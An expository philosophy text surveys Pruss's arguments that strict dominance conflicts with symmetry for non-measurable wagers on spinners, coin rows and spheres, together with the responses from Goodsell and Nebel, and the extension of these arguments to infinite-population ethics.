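In a complete ranking, weak invariance makes every bet exactly as good as its mirror image, by the swapping argument Pruss had already used for comparative probability. So a dollar on A is exactly as good as a dollar on M, and also exactly as good as a dollar on M and 0 together. The last two bets are then equally good, which violates weak dominance. Pruss makes the more general point that, since any rotation amounts to two reflections, a complete ranking that is weakly invariant under reflections must be strongly invariant under rotations.

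Sally can escape this argument by giving up completeness. A commenter on a blog post by Pruss (2022) proposes the same move for a puzzle about the St. Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite. The game with an extra dollar is better than the game without it, but one can hold that neither is comparable to a second, independent game of the same kind. Sally could likewise say that a dollar on A is not comparable to a dollar on M, and that adding the point 0 to M improves that bet without making it comparable to the bet on A. But then she can't call a bet and its mirror image equally good, although they differ only in which way the numbers run around the board. Giving up completeness also doesn't answer Pruss's objection about turning a single wager, because dominance ranks Sally's wager against its rotated version.

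## Can a mere rotation make a wager better in every state?

In the original case, Fred's turn helps Sally only if the pointer first stops at 0, and she can reasonably ignore that possibility when only a dollar is at stake. Pruss's *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* (preprint 2022, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023) answers this reply with another wager on the same spinner. Its payoffs stay within fixed limits, and an extra turn increases the payoff wherever the pointer first stops.

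### Building the wager

Let r again be √2 degrees. Two points of the circle are in the same group if rotating one of them by r some whole number of times, in either direction, gives the other. For example, the group containing the point at 90 degrees also contains the points at about 88.59, 91.41 and 92.83 degrees, and it continues without end in both directions. Every point of the circle belongs to exactly one group. Each group is countable but the circle is not, so there are uncountably many groups.

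Next, we choose one point from each group as its base point. There is no obvious rule for choosing them. We can't take the point with the smallest angle, for example, because every group except the one containing 0 has points closer and closer to 0, and so has no smallest angle. The Axiom of Choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that a set with exactly one point from each group exists, without giving a rule for finding one.

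We can number every point by how many steps of r separate it from its base point, counting clockwise steps as negative. The number is unique because r is irrational. Rotating a point by r raises its number by exactly 1.

If a wager paid this number, its payoffs would have no upper or lower limit. Pruss suggests paying the arctangent of the number instead, which rises whenever the number rises but stays between about −1.571 and 1.571.

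| Steps from the base point | Wager pays | Rotated wager pays | Gain from the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.785 | 0 | 0.785 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 1.107 | 0.322 |
| 100 | 1.5608 | 1.5609 | 0.0001 |

The gain is positive in every state, so the rotated wager strictly dominates the original. Sally should therefore prefer the rotated wager according to strict dominance, but be indifferent between the two according to strong invariance. Ignoring null events no longer removes this conflict, because the gain is not confined to a null event.

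The dollar wager has only two payoffs, so the payoff rises at only one step along the group containing 0. The new wager has infinitely many payoffs, and they rise at every step in every group.

The step number can be thought of as a lottery ticket. The points numbered 0 form a set, the points numbered 1 form a rotated copy of it, and so on for every whole number. If rotated sets are equally likely, the spinner has drawn a whole number at random, with no number favoured. Pruss (2013), in *Infinite lotteries and nonmeasurable sets*, makes the same observation about a closely related family of sets. In such a lottery, "my ticket number plus one" seems just as random as "my ticket number", yet it is always larger. A wager directly on such a lottery that pays the arctangent of the ticket number gives the same conflict without the Axiom of Choice, but philosophers disagree about whether a fair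 lottery with infinitely many tickets is possible. The spinner looks much less suspect than such a lottery.

Most of the gains are tiny, with only twenty of the infinitely many points in each group gaining at least a hundredth of a unit. A comment under Pruss's 2022 blog post on the wager calls the bounded version "a bit less impressive" because no measurable function that is positive everywhere lies below the gain. If the wager pays the step number itself, the gain is exactly 1 in every state. Sally could then pay 0.99 units for the turn and still come out ahead wherever the pointer stopped, and she could do the same for a second turn and a third. That version conflicts even with a principle that applies only when the improvement exceeds some fixed amount, but its payoffs are again unlimited.

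### When the two principles can be combined

In his Proposition 1, Pruss also identifies exactly which symmetries cause this trouble. The result applies to any set of states and any group of symmetries, meaning a collection of rearrangements of the states that includes the reverse of each and the result of doing any two in turn. Given the Axiom of Choice, some ranking of wagers satisfies both strict dominance and strong invariance exactly when every symmetry in the group returns at least one state to itself after finitely many applications.

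If a state eventually returns to where it started, its payoff must also return to its starting value, so the payoff cannot rise at every step. This prevents the conflict, as a rational angle did for the dollar wager. If no state ever returns, as with a turn of √2 degrees, we can group the states, choose base points and number the rest as before.

Pruss still has to show that a suitable ranking exists whenever the condition holds. He ranks wager A at least as high as wager B if some symmetry turns A into a wager that pays at least as much as B in every state. This ranking treats a wager and its rearranged versions as equally good. It also satisfies strict dominance, because a violation would require a symmetry that raises some wager's payoff in every state, and a returning state makes that impossible. Pruss then uses a standard theorem to extend the ranking to a complete one.

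The condition is stricter for weak dominance. Lauwers (2009) proved the corresponding result for rearrangements of an endless list of positions in *Ordering infinite utility streams*. A rearrangement avoids conflict with weak dominance only if it returns *every* position to itself after finitely many applications. One endless cycle is enough for a conflict, just as the single group containing 0 was enough in the 2013 paper.

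### A row of coins

Pruss's next example uses coins instead of a spinner. A line of people stretches endlessly in both directions, and each person flips a fair coin. A wager assigns a payoff to each possible row of heads and tails, and the shifted wager pays what the original would pay if the row were read from one place further along. If every coin lands heads, the shift leaves the row unchanged, so by Proposition 1 strict dominance is compatible with indifference to shifts.

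A shifted wager can, however, almost strictly dominate the original. Call a row periodic if it repeats after some finite number of places, as heads, tails, heads, tails does. Exactly 2ᵐ rows repeat every m places, so there are only countably many periodic rows. Each has probability zero, so together they form a null event. No shift returns any other row to itself, so we can group the rows that are shifts of one another, choose a base row in each group, and pay the arctangent of the number of shifts from it. The wager pays nothing on the periodic rows. The shifted wager then pays more on every row outside that null event and the same on the periodic rows.

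Pruss argues that it is hard to justify accepting strict dominance while rejecting the almost strict principle. Suppose an ideal agent, Alice, compares two wagers, one of which is better outside a null event and no worse on it. If she became completely certain that the null event had not happened, she would prefer the better wager by strict dominance. She has no reason to worry about the null event either, since it is negligible and she would lose nothing by that choice if it happened.

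The combination has another odd result. Suppose Alice is indifferent between the coin wager and its shifted version, and someone adds a cent to the shifted version on the periodic rows only. With the cent, the shifted version beats the original in every state, so by strict dominance she must prefer it. If her preferences are transitive, she must also prefer it to the shifted version without the cent. She would then be indifferent to a gain on almost every row but care about a cent on rows whose total probability is zero.

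The coin example matters because someone who doubts that any spinner is perfectly symmetric can still accept that it doesn't matter where we start reading an endless row of fair coins. Williamson's argument that an endless run of heads has probability zero relies on the same idea. Pruss concludes that anyone who finds that argument compelling has reason to give up almost strict dominance, and with it strict dominance.

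### Why the wager has no expected value

The spinner wager cannot be measurable. Let V be the wager and V′ its rotated version. If V were measurable, it would have an expected value, because its payoffs stay within fixed limits. V′ would have the same expected value, because rotation doesn't change lengths on the circle. But then

E(V′ − V) = E(V′) − E(V) = 0

although V′ − V is positive in every state, and a measurable quantity that is always positive has a positive average. So V has no expected value, and a similar argument applies to the coin wager.

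Strict dominance and strong invariance do not conflict for measurable wagers. Pruss's Proposition 2 states that ranking these wagers by expected utility satisfies both, as long as the symmetries leave the probabilities unchanged and the probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for an infinite list of non-overlapping events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

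Pruss uses a lottery over all the integers to show that this last condition matters. If probabilities need only add over finitely many events, they can be assigned so that shifting the ticket numbers doesn't change them. Every finite set of tickets then has probability zero. Let one wager pay nothing, and let another pay 1/(1 + |n|) if ticket n wins. The second is better in every state. But it pays more than a hundredth on only 197 tickets, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is at most a hundredth. The same argument works for any positive number, so its expected utility is zero and the two wagers tie.

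We can give V an expected value if we give up countable additivity, because we can then assign a probability to every set of points on the circle without breaking rotational symmetry. But V and V′ would have equal expected utilities, even though V′ is better in every state. Ranking wagers by these expected utilities therefore preserves symmetry but violates strict dominance.

### Only wagers that someone could implement

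Pruss would like to keep something close to strict dominance. Under non-strict dominance, a wager that never pays less than another is at least as good. This principle is compatible with any symmetry, but even a person indifferent between all wagers satisfies it. He therefore suggests restricting strict dominance to wagers that someone could actually implement as a game.

The case for this restriction draws on work about infinite lotteries. Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, examined attempts to build such a lottery from ordinary random devices and found that in every case either the machine gives a readable result, which has probability zero, or its result has a probability above zero but nobody can read it. Pruss adapted his wager from Norton's construction, and it has the same problem. To pay Sally, Fred must know how many steps the pointer is from a base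 point, but he has no way to find out which point that is. If only measurable wagers can be implemented, then by Proposition 2 strict dominance and symmetry are compatible.

How much this achieves depends on what "implement" means. If the game must be physically possible, the restriction excludes far more than V. No instrument can detect whether a pointer has stopped at exactly 90 degrees, so the restriction also excludes a dollar bet on that point, even though the bet is measurable. A decision theorist who is willing to discuss an ideal spinner's exact stopping points can hardly object that nobody could build V.

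Pruss considers the stronger claim that such a game may be impossible even in principle. As far as anyone knows, deliberately making the choices behind V would take nested supertasks, where a supertask is an infinite series of actions completed in a finite time. He doubts that supertasks are possible and suggests that the conflict between dominance and symmetry may be another reason to doubt it.

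*Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* (Dorr 2023) describes a device that makes the stronger claim look less secure. God paints each point on the rim of a spinner black or white, so that the white points form a non-measurable set. He then covers the paint with a grey coating and fits a lamp that lights when the pointer stops at a white point. The lamp works even if nobody knows which points are white. Dorr uses the device in a different debate, over whether a rational person can lack a precise degree of belief, but a spinner that displayed Sally's payoff would implement V in the same way. The description contains no obvious contradiction, so Pruss needs his independent argument against infinite processes of this kind.

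The restriction also excludes some easy judgements. V with a dollar added in every state seems better than V, whether or not anyone could implement either wager, but the restricted principle doesn't rank the two. Goodsell and Nebel make a similar complaint about theorists who refuse to compare the probabilities of non-measurable sets. Surely the pointer is at least as likely to stop in a set as in any part of it, and forecasters compare the chances of rain and heavy rain without first checking that the events are measurable.

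One could instead reject the Axiom of Choice. In some versions of set theory with a weaker axiom, every set of points on the circle is measurable, so V does not exist. Pruss assumes the full axiom because mathematicians widely accept it.

### Giving up symmetry instead

In a July 2025 article in *Mind*, Goodsell and Nebel keep dominance and reject symmetry. Their main argument needs only two outcomes, one better than the other, and concerns the device that sends a particle to a random point on a sphere. It uses Raphael Robinson's 1947 theorem that a sphere's surface can be divided into four pieces so that one rotation carries piece 2 onto pieces 2, 3 and 4 together, and another carries piece 3 onto pieces 1, 2 and 3 together.

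One bet pays a dollar if the particle lands in piece 2, and another pays a dollar if it lands in piece 2, 3 or 4. Each bet is a rotated version of the other, so by symmetry neither is better. But the second pays whenever the first does, and it also pays on pieces 3 and 4. By the cautious dominance principle that Goodsell and Nebel defend, the second is better unless landing in piece 3 or 4 is exactly as likely as an impossibility. Since neither bet is better, landing there must be exactly that likely. The same comparison for piece 3 shows that landing in piece 1 or 2 is also exactly as likely as an impossibility. This is absurd, because the particle must land in one of the four pieces.

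The division leads to a contradiction even without bets. By symmetry, piece 2 is exactly as likely as pieces 2, 3 and 4 together. Adding piece 1 to both sides makes pieces 1 and 2 together as likely as the whole sphere, which leaves no probability for pieces 3 and 4. But the same argument starting from piece 3 makes pieces 3 and 4 together as likely as the whole sphere.

Goodsell and Nebel are responding to Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2022 that sets like these have imprecise probabilities, in this case the whole range from 0 to 1. A defender of that view could reply that landing in piece 3 or 4 is neither exactly as likely as an impossibility nor more likely than one, and that dominance shouldn't apply to such events. Goodsell and Nebel answer with Pruss's theorem. Every rotation of a sphere leaves the two ends of its axis fixed, so by Proposition 1 strict dominance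 alone causes no conflict. But if the angle is irrational, we can group all the other points and let the payoffs rise along each group as before. The rotated wager is then better at every point except those two, and a defender of symmetry who denies that it is better overall has to ignore all of these improvements.

The sphere argument does not apply to the spinner, because no division of a circle into finitely many pieces has these properties. On the circle, the argument against symmetry depends on wagers with infinitely many payoffs.

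Goodsell and Nebel conclude that we must reject symmetry, at least for non-measurable sets, and that a rotated wager can be better than the original. They don't recommend replacing symmetry with weak invariance, which on the sphere rules out a complete ranking of events by probability. They prove that weak invariance also conflicts with everyday judgements, such as that the particle is likely to land on red if 999 of 1,000 equal segments are red. They add that once we limit symmetry to measurable sets, defenders of regularity have less reason to accept even that.

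That last point seems to overstate the case for regularity. The original rotation case uses only the simple set A, so a paradox about sets with no known rule is a weak reason to give up symmetry there. Rejecting symmetry for V is also hard to justify, because Fred turns the pointer in the same way whatever the payoff rule is, and nothing about the spinner explains why the turn should be worth something under one rule and nothing under another. Goodsell and Nebel grant that failures of symmetry are very counterintuitive, but argue that any view about non-measurable regions will have similar consequences. Their position at least gives a verdict on V, while Pruss's restricted principle gives none.

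### Endless populations

Proposition 1 doesn't use probability, so we can read the "states" as people and a "wager" as a distribution of goods among them. Strict dominance then becomes what economists call the weak Pareto condition, that if one distribution is better than another for everyone, it is better overall. Strong invariance becomes the condition that shifting the whole distribution along makes it neither better nor worse.

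Pruss imagines people living at every intersection of an endless three-dimensional grid. Each person has an amount of good equal to the arctangent of her east–west coordinate. If the distribution shifts one place west, everyone receives what her eastern neighbour had and is better off, though the pattern is the same. A ranking that is unaffected by such shifts must rank the two distributions equally, so it cannot always rank a distribution higher when it is better for everyone.

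This version is harder to dismiss than the spinner because its payoff rule is explicit, so it doesn't depend on the Axiom of Choice, and because it involves no chance, so nobody can object that Fred couldn't run the game. Pruss suggests that location in space and time may matter morally, or that the weak Pareto condition is suspect. Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero had already rejected the condition for infinite worlds and defended a principle of indifference between worlds with the same structure. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) defended the condition against them in *Infinite Utilitarianism*.

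Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, also side with Pareto. They require only that rearranging two distributions in the same way never changes their ranking, the counterpart of weak invariance. They argue that this is impartial enough, since ranking distributions by dominance alone favours no particular person, even though it does not always rank a distribution equally with its rearrangements. No complete ranking satisfies both this requirement and the strong Pareto condition, the counterpart of weak dominance.

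Some rankings that meet both conditions still compare many pairs of distributions. Goodman and Lederman's preferred one adds up the differences between two distributions person by person, and ranks them only if the order of adding doesn't affect the result. For distributions with finitely many levels of welfare, they prove that no ranking meeting their conditions compares more pairs, given one further assumption about mixing distributions. The grid has infinitely many levels, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but the same method ranks the shifted distribution as better because every person's difference is positive.
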